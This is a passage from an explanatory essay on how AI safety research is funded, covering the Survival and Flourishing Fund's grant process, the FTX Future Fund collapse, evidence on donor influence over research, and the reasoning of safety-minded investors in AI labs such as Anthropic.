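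X therefore gets $600,000 and Y gets $200,000. The marginal value (the value of one more dollar) is now 4 for both. If x and y are the two grants in millions of dollars, then 10 − 10x = 6 − 10y and x + y = 0.8, and the only solution is x = 0.6 and y = 0.2. This division produces 5.2 million units of good. Giving everything to X, or $400,000 to each applicant, would produce 4.8 million.

The result is only as accurate as the curves. Suppose Y persuades the recommender that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000. Its first dollar is still worth 6, but the value of each further dollar now falls half as fast, so Y's grant rises from $200,000 to about $267,000 even though its best work has not improved. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they could spend, and recommenders have to guard against it.

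The process favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, all of it from the three recommenders on a "fairness" track and none from the six on the main track. This gives unusual ideas a chance in a young field where experts disagree, but it also lets a single recommender fund something that the others think useless or harmful. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports a recommendation of $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although more than one recommender publicly opposed it.

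Most of Tallinn's grants now go to independent organisations, and universities receive little of this money directly. In 2024 about $1.7 million of the $19.9 million round went to university groups, including ones at Cambridge, Brown, Berkeley and the Australian National University. In 2025 the round grew to $34.9 million, but the listed grants to universities fell to $582,000, less than 2% of the total, which Cornell, Oxford and Toronto shared. Some researchers with university connections get money through outside charities. The Oxford China Policy Lab, for example, was due to receive $719,000 through the Berkeley nonprofit.

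The 2025 round also offered applicants "matching pledges", which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. At a one-to-one rate, an organisation with a $100,000 pledge must raise another $100,000 to collect all of it. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the round, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the app's calculations. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) explained that the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested" and that he wanted applicants to seek support more widely.

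### When the money comes from one fortune

Choosing researchers carefully does not protect them if the donor's money disappears. The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried paid for, opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, an average of about $500,000 each. Howcroft calculated from the fund's announcements that university projects received more than $13 million. The fund awarded more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at universities including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge.

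FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that it would probably not honour its promises. One of them was Nick Beckstead, who had earlier investigated the second Berkeley grant for Open Philanthropy, so the fund had experienced grant-makers. Kettnaker had won $158,000 from the fund for his PhD but had received none of it. His Cambridge college gave him until the end of January to find other funding. He could not find any and left the day after the deadline.

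Researchers who had already received money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company repay creditors by recovering some of its past payments, including those made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money by the end of the month and threatened legal action against those who refused. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. He said none he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and he expected many to wait.

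The University of Toronto decided to return its full grant of nearly $500,000, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Two other Canadian universities, Western and Ottawa, did not say whether they would keep their grants. Stanford agreed to return about $5.5 million, although it told Pollard (2023) that the gifts had been largely for research on pandemics and their prevention. Stanford had received the gifts between November 2021 and May 2022, at least five months before the bankruptcy, so a university might return a gift even if it was made outside the 90 days.

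FTX had two years from its bankruptcy to sue recipients. The deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without an extension, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum. Most grantees whom FTX had not sued by then could probably keep their money, though one grantee commented that the limit under New Zealand law was six years. A university can reduce the risk that a funder stops paying partway through a student's course by collecting the whole grant before the course begins, but this does not prevent a later demand for repayment.

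The collapse also affected researchers who had never dealt with FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund, another source of grants for AI safety, became more selective at the end of 2022 because the field had less money. If it had applied its new standard earlier that year, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it made, according to the fund's *April 2023* (2023). The fund got about 45% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy and was trying to become more independent.

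Tallinn's fortune carries a more ordinary risk, that its value may fall. Coinspeaker's *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm* (2020), citing Kahn's profile in Fortune, reported that he held most of his wealth in the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. He also tied the minimum he promised to give each year to ether's lowest price that year. The minimum was $14.4 million in 2021 and $42 million in 2024. He gave more than he had promised in both years, but if ether's lowest price in 2024 had been half what it was, the minimum would have been $21 million. A professor who takes on a doctoral student needs money for four years and cannot base a plan on such a promise.

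A rising ether price causes difficulties too. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn mentioned a large charitable project that he would probably report later if ether held its price, because the S-process alone could not handle that much money. About three years later, he described fierce competition for the same fund's money.

Many small donors would be a steadier source of money, but they give much less. Longview, a charity that advises donors, says its pooled fund for reducing dangers from new technology received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025. Tallinn's 2025 round was more than 20 times as large.

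### Public money

Governments can offer universities longer and steadier support, though they may want different research. In June 2026 the UK announced up to £60 million over six years for two AI labs, one led by Oxford and one by University College London. Each lab also has £2 million to hire at least ten doctoral students. The government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* emphasises lower costs, dependability and wider use by businesses and public services.

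Researchers in the Oxford lab's three programmes will look for ways to train AI with less computing power, build systems that help scientists make discoveries, and teach robots to learn from limited data. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* also says the systems should operate safely, but none of the programmes is mainly about preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm. The London lab will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. More dependable systems might prevent some accidents, but a funder worried about a race to build powerful AI could regard cheaper training as a new danger, because more groups could afford it.

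The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds research closer to what the private donors want. Its alignment grants pay for work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, which falls entirely within AI safety.

| Source | Amount | How much is AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.9 million, including $9.7 million in matching pledges | Most concerns the risks of AI, but this includes campaigning and journalism; about a tenth is for biology and other subjects |
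| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $20–40 million planned | Up to about 70%; the rest is for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement |
| AI2050, 2025 group | More than $18 million | Part; one of the two Oxford fellowships is for safety |
| Two UK university labs, from 2026 | Up to £60 million over six years | Little, judging by their stated aims |

The 2026 figures for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund are estimates the fund made before the round. It set aside $6 million to $12 million for the three subjects outside its main round, and welcomed applications on those subjects that were unrelated to AI.

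The British labs' money averages £10 million a year, which is less than half of what Tallinn's fund expected to distribute in 2025 but roughly twenty times what that fund recommended directly to universities. Academics with a plan for cheaper AI can now apply to a large public programme, but those who want to study how AI might escape human control still depend heavily on a few private donors and a few specialised public grants.

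## Checking whether a donor's money shapes the research

People who rely on privately funded AI safety research need a way to tell whether the money has affected it. A donor can influence which questions researchers ask, what they report finding, and who stays in the field.

If a donor's money affects which questions researchers study, we would expect them to change topics after winning a grant, or to work on different topics from similar colleagues with other funders. If it affects their findings, teams studying the same question should reach different answers depending on who funds them. Measuring the effect on careers would require tracking both successful and rejected grant applicants and comparing how many in each group were still in the field several years later.

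The tobacco industry influenced research largely by choosing which questions to fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how cigarette companies set up a council to support independent scientists working on tobacco and health. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and funded nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive. Much of the research was sound, so checking the papers one at a time would not have exposed the industry's influence. The companies' motives became public only through litigation, in 1998.

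### Company money in computer science

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could trace the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received company money at some point. When they also counted past jobs, internships and doctoral funding, the share rose to 84%.

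The other 118 professors published too little about their funding to be classified. The true share who had taken company money is therefore between 29%, if none of these 118 had, and 73%, if all of them had.

Professors who write about the ethics of AI were a particular concern, because governments rely on academics for advice. Abdalla and Abdalla could trace the funding of 33 of them, and 19 (58%) had taken company money. The share was the same among the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of whom had taken it. The companies therefore do not seem to have singled out ethicists at these universities.

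Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what the funded and unfunded professors wrote. They also counted a single award from years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. Their figures show that many professors had a reason to avoid annoying a technology company, but not that any of them acted on it.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using the acknowledgements to identify funders. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

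Company-funded papers cited work from only a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with public or charitable funding and 72% for papers with no funding. They also cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. Gnewuch and colleagues call this insularity, but the tendency to cite papers from the same group was even stronger in the other two groups.

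Two of the results look stronger than they are. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or charitable funding. But they set the threshold for each group at its own h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed only 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with public or charitable funding needed 893. They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and treat it as explaining 13.3% of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

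Donors such as Tallinn are hard to find in these data, because Gnewuch and colleagues group charities with governments. A grant from Open Philanthropy counts the same as one from the European Union. The data also stop in 2022. The yearly number of AI safety papers has since risen about ninefold, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of the field's grants, papers and organisations.

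### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects findings, because many teams run similar trials and most of them name their sponsors. In 2012 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 studies that compared company-funded research with other research. Company-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome, with a likely range of 1.21 to 1.44, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured the treatment, about 66 of every 100 company-funded trials would. Cochrane's 2017 update included 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and found similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

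In the 2012 review, company-funded trials did no worse than other trials on the usual measures of bias. One possible explanation was that some authors drew conclusions their data did not support. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed this.

Some reviews have found no effect. In surgery, five of eleven studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients. But 32 of the 40 company-funded trials were positive (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 independent ones (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is close to Cochrane's, and with only 11 independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real effect.

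Only part of this carries over to AI safety. A drug company sells the drug its scientists are testing, so it profits from a favourable answer. Donors to AI safety research usually have no product at stake, although several own shares in AI labs. The results of one drug trial can also be compared with those of the next, which isn't true of a philosopher's argument about what machines might want. Researchers know less about how company money affects basic science than about how it affects drug trials, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, and much AI safety research is closer to basic science. The comparison works best for safety tests of a particular AI model, because two teams with different funders could run the same test.

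### Money and careers in AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job at a technology company and follows safety research through the community's forums. They argue that many of the FTX Future Fund's grants strengthened this community and spread its ideas to outsiders.

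The evidence here is mainly about who enters the field. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone who runs online training programmes said that people often described being encouraged personally at workshops and other in-person events. Donors pay for many such events, so they can affect who joins the field long before anyone applies for a research grant. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of shared convictions.

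Campos and Schiff argue more directly, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that donors influence the field. Open Philanthropy had granted the field $330 million by 2023, which they say let the funder "express its strategic preferences" through training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. Some promising topics have only a few dozen researchers, so one large funder's misjudgement could do a lot of harm.

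But donors do not seem to choose every topic. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, yet the number of papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. AI labs do much of this work, and the grant figures don't include their internal spending, so company money may explain some of the growth.

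Grants for governance research, by contrast, rose before the publications did, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, as one would expect if donors had helped to create the subject. Public interest after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably contributed too. The dataset is one person's work and contains mistakes (it lists the 2016 Berkeley grant as lasting two years instead of five), so these broad patterns are more reliable than the exact figures.

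Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* warns that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside academia may have lost some of academia's strengths while escaping some of its faults. A researcher who trains, publishes and finds funding within one small community also has few alternatives after a quarrel.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the study of existential risk. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped found and fund. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", mixed moral values into its analysis of danger. They also saw too little evidence for differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. They wanted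 a wider range of researchers and more democratic policymaking.

In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how the paper was written. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. Cremer wrote that the two authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some readers tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars warned privately that criticising leading figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the authors but said they would not have dared to write the paper themselves.

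Cremer did not accuse any funder of making a threat, and wrote of the scholars' fears: "We don’t know if these concerns are warranted."

Several funders replied underneath. Will MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A commenter answering for Open Philanthropy welcomed the paper and said that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry had not spoken for the organization. Another grant-maker promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions.

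Other commenters blamed the paper for its reception. One said that it covered too much, asserted points without arguing for them, and ignored obvious replies. The same commenter thought funders could reasonably drop people whose work was consistently bad, though not over this paper. The authors answered that nobody held the field's best-known texts to such a high standard. According to a later comment, the paper once had a third author who had publicly attacked prominent people in the field, so some reviewers may have been reacting to that person.

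The episode is good evidence that researchers feared the funders, but it contains no evidence that a funder retaliated. One anonymous commenter wrote that open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant from an effective altruist organisation. Even groundless fear can affect research by leading researchers to abandon critical papers, which nobody can then count. To learn how common this was, an investigator would have to interview researchers in confidence and ask what they had decided not to publish.

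Cremer had also asked for changes to how the movement handled its money, including breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and paying for critical work. *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes Cremer as saying, "I was entirely unsuccessful in inspiring EAs to implement any of my suggestions." In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that effective altruists funded, populated and drove existential risk research.

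### Replies on behalf of the donors

One reply is that few others would pay for this research, so much of it would not exist without private donors. This argument has weakened, because governments have spent more on the field than philanthropists since about 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. It lists about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and the taskforce that preceded it, and $144 million for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. But £100 million of the British money was for the government's own team, so university researchers gained much less than the total.

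The funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and received 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk, which it had not specifically funded. Cremer wanted to change who controls the money, and prizes for challenging Open Philanthropy's forecasts don't do that.

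A third possibility is that researchers choose funders who already agree with them. Suppose 100 researchers apply to a donor who worries about human extinction, and 80 of them already share the worry. If the donor picks 20 people and 16 of them share it, the proportion is the same as among the applicants. The donor has changed nobody's mind and shown no preference for people who agree, but the grant winners may still be much more worried than the rest of their profession. The grants will also pay for their salaries and students after other researchers have left the field, so their views could still spread through it.

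A researcher could separate these effects by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call would suit such a study if the institute released the reviewers' scores. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Gnewuch and colleagues could do this, because they had no list of unsuccessful applicants.

Donors have probably affected who works on AI safety and which subjects have grown. So far, there is very little evidence on whether they have changed what researchers find.

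### Terms to write into the gift

The agreement should let researchers publish whatever they find. A donor might have 30 days to read and comment on a draft, but no right to delay or change it. When Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded Vox $200,000 for a reporting project, the terms let the journalists own their work and keep their editorial independence, according to Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). A university can ask for similar terms.

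An outsider can check by requesting the donor's agreement with the university. Freedom of information laws cover Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, though these universities may black out parts of the agreement. Stanford is private and can refuse the request. An outsider can also look for published work that the donor would probably dislike, such as Kemp's paper with Cremer.

Donors should stay off the panels that appoint researchers, and most panel members should come from outside the centre. Eminent members are not enough, as the tobacco council had distinguished scientific advisers but lawyers usually made the decisions. A reader should therefore ask the university who sat on past panels and find out who could overrule them. Tallinn, for example, can overrule the advisers in his own grant programme. A drawback of outside members is that they may prefer candidates with conventional academic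 careers.

Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a complete funding history. Without this information, they could not classify 118 professors. A reader can compare a centre's list of donors with the grants that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish. If a donor reports a grant to the centre but the centre does not list that donor, the centre's list is incomplete.

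Disclosure makes bias easier to study but may not reduce it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials that made their full protocol available and 84% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For research on technology's effects on society, Abdalla and Abdalla would go beyond disclosure and require financial independence from technology companies. They also suggest letting companies pay into national funding bodies or departments without any say in which researcher gets the money.

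Having several funders may help more. In the same set of trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this gap may exist because companies test their most promising drugs without outside funding.

A centre's funders should also be independent of one another. The Long-Term Future Fund has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, so a centre with grants from both would be less secure than it looked. Having several funders helps even if they are like-minded, because a researcher who has upset one can apply to another, as a commenter on *Democratising Risk* pointed out. A reader can check how much a centre depends on one donor by dividing the largest donor's payments by the centre's total income. A university might limit that share to 50% after the first five years. Bostrom's institute would have exceeded the limit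 while Martin's school was its main funder.

A run-off period protects researchers when a donor leaves. The donor might agree to fund the centre for two years after giving notice, so that nobody loses their salary right after publishing something the donor dislikes. The university should collect this money in advance, in case the donor goes bankrupt as FTX did. A centre that spends £1 million a year would need £2 million in reserve.

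If the university publishes the centre's accounts, a reader can divide the reserve by annual spending to see how many years it would last. The agreement should also let the centre spend the reserve without new permission from its host, because Bostrom's institute still had plenty of money when its host faculty stopped it from hiring.

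## Deciding whether to invest in a lab one thinks dangerous

Labs use the money from new shares to build the technology that some donors fear, so the donors who have bought them have had to explain why. They have given four reasons: to watch the lab's progress, to keep out investors who care less about safety, to have someone inside who argues for caution, and to earn money for safety work.

### Why worried investors bought shares

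Musk bought shares in DeepMind before Google acquired it in 2014. He later told Vanity Fair that the stake gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", in an interview summarised in AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). He thought people greatly underestimated how fast AI was improving because they saw few robots in everyday life. A lab chooses when to publish its results, so an investor may learn months before the public how capable its systems are and can warn others while there is time to prepare.

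Access to a lab's reports is a good reason to take a small stake, since an investor with 1% who receives the same reports as one with 20% learns just as much. The investor must also be free to use the information. A confidentiality agreement may allow a general warning but forbid publishing the test results behind it.

Tallinn's reason for investing, to "displace money that doesn't care", depends on a young company selling a limited number of shares in each round. If a worried investor buys them, a venture capital fund cannot, so the fund has no vote to use in pressing for an early release and its clients receive none of the profits.

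Tallinn also wanted influence inside Anthropic. Semafor reports that he did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who was by then working at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had previously led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, and Tallinn considered him "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". A director hears about a company's plans before it carries them out, when they are easier to change. Founders may also listen to advice from an early backer that they would ignore from a campaigner.

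Tallinn explained the financial reason in an online discussion in 2025. His policy was roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he thought Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed similar policies. The proceeds can be very large. Anthropic's first round valued the company at about $1 billion, so $1 million bought about 0.1% of it. If later rounds diluted that stake by half, the stake was worth about $480 million at the valuation of May 2026, nearly fourteen times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in its 2025 round.

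An investor cannot fully pursue all of these aims at once. Selling shares to pay for research means giving up the votes that come with them, and publicly calling the company dangerous may lower the price of the shares he hopes to sell.

### How much money a replaceable investor adds

Suppose a worried investor puts $50 million into a lab, and there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have supplied the same sum. The investment then adds only $5 million to the lab's expected capital. The rest of its effect is on who holds the shares. If $50 million buys a tenth of the company, the worried investor now holds a stake that a commercial investor would probably have held.

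The result depends on the chance of a replacement. If it is only 50%, the investment adds $25 million. Displaced investors can also put their money into rival labs. In the 90% case, commercial investors keep an expected $45 million, and if a fifth of that goes to rivals, they receive $9 million, more than the first lab gained. Some of the rivals would have found that money elsewhere, so the true increase is smaller, but displacement can move careless investors' money to another lab without reducing the total.

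Tallinn believes Anthropic could easily have raised as much money without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. He wrote in 2025 that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists had funded several other companies started by people who left OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic's founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a large part in their early strategy.

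Tallinn has an interest in this answer, since it makes him less responsible for what Anthropic built. But one of his critics in the same discussion accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. On the other side, the journalist Karen Hao concluded from her reporting on OpenAI that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put unlimited sums into ever larger models until ChatGPT had succeeded. This matters more for funding rounds in the billions than for Anthropic's first $124 million. A 90% chance of replacement seems reasonable for that round, though nobody can know what would have happened.

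The early investors also supplied more than money. Tallinn conceded that having safety-minded backers might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, although he was unsure. A commercial fund could have replaced his $50 million, but it could not have reassured worried engineers in the same way.

Researchers have studied whether other investors with social aims fund companies that commercial investors would have funded anyway. *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, a working paper by Cole, Jeng and colleagues, found that such investors are more patient, tolerate more risk and invest more often in disadvantaged areas and new industries. Jason Rittenberg still describes the paper's overall verdict as negative, but he warns that the paper has several shortcomings and that nobody should base a decision on it alone.

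### When shareholders can change a company

Economists have studied similar choices for investors worried about pollution. An investor can use "voice", by voting or arguing as a shareholder, or "exit", by selling the shares or refusing to buy them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a mathematical model.

In their model, a dirty company causes harm *h*, which it can avoid by paying a fixed cost *d*. Society gains from the cleanup if *h* exceeds *d*. Everybody knows the size of the harm, which is spread so widely that no individual suffers much of it. Each shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, where 0 means complete selfishness. The shareholders own small, diversified stakes and hold a binding vote on whether the company should be clean.

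Suppose a company causes $300 million of harm that it could prevent for $100 million, a net gain to society of $200 million. A shareholder with one millionth of the company loses $100 if it cleans up. Even if he values a dollar to other people at only a tenth of a cent (λ = 0.001), the gain counts for $200,000 in his decision, so he votes to clean up. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that voice produces the best outcome for society whenever a majority of shareholders care even slightly about others, but achieves nothing if the majority are completely selfish.

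Exit works less well than voice in the model. When worried investors sell, the share price falls, and some managers clean up to restore it. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall. Unless everybody cares a good deal about other people, exit cannot produce the best outcome, and it can make matters worse by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the harm they prevent. Exit does work better than voice when most shareholders are selfish.

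Unlike this company, an AI lab has founders and large investors who own too much of it to ignore the cost. In the example above, a founder with 20% would lose $20 million from the clean-up and would support it only if λ were above 0.1, whereas 0.001 was more than enough for the small shareholder. Investors in a private lab also do not normally get a binding vote on whether to train a model.

The shareholders of a lab also disagree about how large the harm is, whereas everybody in the model knows its size. If they all believed that a new AI system might kill everyone, even the selfish ones would vote against training it, because they would die too. A worried investor therefore has to persuade the others that the danger is real, and owning shares helps with this only if it gives the investor better evidence or makes the others more willing to listen.

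A small shareholder can sometimes put a formal proposal to all of a company's shareholders. When Roth Tran wrote her paper on charitable endowments, which appears below, US rules let anyone who had held $2,000 of a listed company's shares for a year do this. An investor who only wants to make proposals therefore doesn't need a large stake, but investors in Anthropic could not use this route until its shares were listed in 2026.

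### Paying a company to be more careful

*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) models a founder who needs outside money and can use either a dirty method or a clean one. Both bring in the same revenue, but the clean method costs more and does less harm. Commercial investors have plenty of money and care only about profit. A fund with social aims can see which method the founder uses and can write it into a contract. No investor can see how hard the founder works, which limits how much investors will lend.

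The central result is easiest to see without that limit. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, can bring in $150 million in revenue from a new model. A rushed version costs $100 million to build and does $80 million of harm to other people, while a careful version costs $120 million and does $10 million of harm. The rushed version makes $50 million in profit and the careful one $30 million, so commercial investors prefer to fund the rushed one. If a worried fund just buys Larkfield shares at the market price, Larkfield will still build the rushed version.

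To get Larkfield to build the careful version, the fund has to make up the $20 million of lost profit, for instance by paying $20 million more than the shares are worth on that condition. It then prevents $70 million of harm at a cost of $20 million. If Larkfield's founders had intended to be careful anyway, the fund would prevent nothing. Oehmke and Opp therefore argue that a fund must compare the harm a company does with the harm it would have done without the investment, and be willing to lose money. By this standard, investing in a dangerous company can do more good than investing in a safe one, because there is more harm to prevent.

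They also show how the deal could work. The company issues two classes of shares, and the fund pays extra for the class that controls the choice of method. This would be difficult at an AI lab, where outsiders may be unable to tell a careful training run from a rushed one. According to other research they cite, when a company cannot make a believable promise, a worried funder does better to invest in it than to subsidize it from outside.

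The early investors in Anthropic do not appear to have paid extra for their shares. Tallinn thought that Anthropic might have got a better valuation from commercial investors, so it may have sold him shares for less than others would have paid. If so, the founders made the financial sacrifice. They may have chosen investors who worried about AI because they already intended to be careful, in which case the choice is a sign of good intentions that the investors did not create.

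A deeper difficulty in applying the model is that it assumes clean production is good for society, so a fund can do good by helping a clean company grow. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he was not sure anybody should be building such systems. For someone who holds that view, helping even a careful lab grow may increase the danger.

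Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model investors competing for companies that are valuable to society. Each company is matched with an investor, and some investors want social benefits as well as profit. Green and Roth find strategies that do more good and earn more than the most common kinds of social investing. Oehmke and Opp report that an earlier version of the paper also found that funds that buy socially valuable companies without considering what their money changes end up bidding against the funds that do consider it, which reduces both the good they do and their profits.

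Green and Roth also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. For example, higher profits could attract commercial investors to a useful company, leaving worried investors free to fund something that nobody else will. Anthropic was attractive to commercial investors from the beginning, so a worried investor had a better chance of adding something the market would not supply by funding a safety research group that would never make a profit.

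### Mission hedging

None of these models includes what Tallinn does with his profits. An investor who changes nothing at a lab could still do good by giving those profits to safety research, and might have a reason to own AI shares in particular. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, uses the term "mission hedging" for holding assets that gain value when the problem a charity is trying to solve gets worse. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, might buy tobacco shares. If more people smoke, tobacco companies earn more, and the foundation has more money when it needs more.

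In the model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then an event changes both the level of the harmful activity and the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation then spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Hedging is worthwhile if an extra dollar does more good when the harm is greater. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit would meet this condition, since it helps more people when there are more smokers. The condition would also hold if each additional piece of damage were worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat.

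If the foundation starts with *a* dollars and moves a small share of them from asset *k* to asset *j*, the gain for each unit of that share is

*a* × Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + *a* × E(*U*) × E(*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

Here *U* is the good that one more dollar would do, *r*ⱼ and *r*ₖ are the returns on the two assets, and E is the expected value. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if asset *j* tends to do better than asset *k* when an extra dollar is most useful. An ordinary investor would look for a higher average return, which the second term measures. The first term is the gain from hedging, and it can be positive even if both assets have the same average return.

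Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI advances quickly, and that a dollar spent on safety research produces three units of value if it does and one if it does not. Each dollar invested in an AI share returns $4 if AI advances quickly and a third of a dollar if it does not. A dollar invested in a fund that covers the whole economy returns $1.25 in either case.

| Investment of $1 | Value from the fast case | Value from the slow case | Total |
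|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3 | 0.75 × ⅓ × 1 = 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Broad fund | 0.25 × 1.25 × 3 = 0.9375 | 0.75 × 1.25 × 1 = 0.9375 | 1.875 |

The AI share produces 73% more value, although its average return is also $1.25. The whole advantage comes from having the money when it is most useful. Tallinn made the same argument without the mathematics in 2025, writing that his philanthropy was more needed in worlds where AI progressed faster.

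However, the investor must be able to sell in time. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and if AI advances quickly there may be little time to find a buyer and make grants. If the investor can sell only 40% of the holding in the fast case, the share produces 0.4 × 3 + 0.25 = 1.45 units, less than the broad fund. It matches the fund if the investor can sell about 54%. Tallinn called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and said that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. The stock market listing in November 2026 made Anthropic's shares easier to sell, but an investor in 2021 could not have counted on it.

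The case for hedging also depends on what other donors own. If many of them hold the same shares, they will all be rich in the fast case, and safety researchers may have more money than they can use well. If a dollar then does only half as much good as in the slow case, the AI share produces 0.75 units and the broad fund about 1.09. Hedging is therefore most useful to the first few donors who do it, and much less useful once other donors already own a lot of Anthropic.

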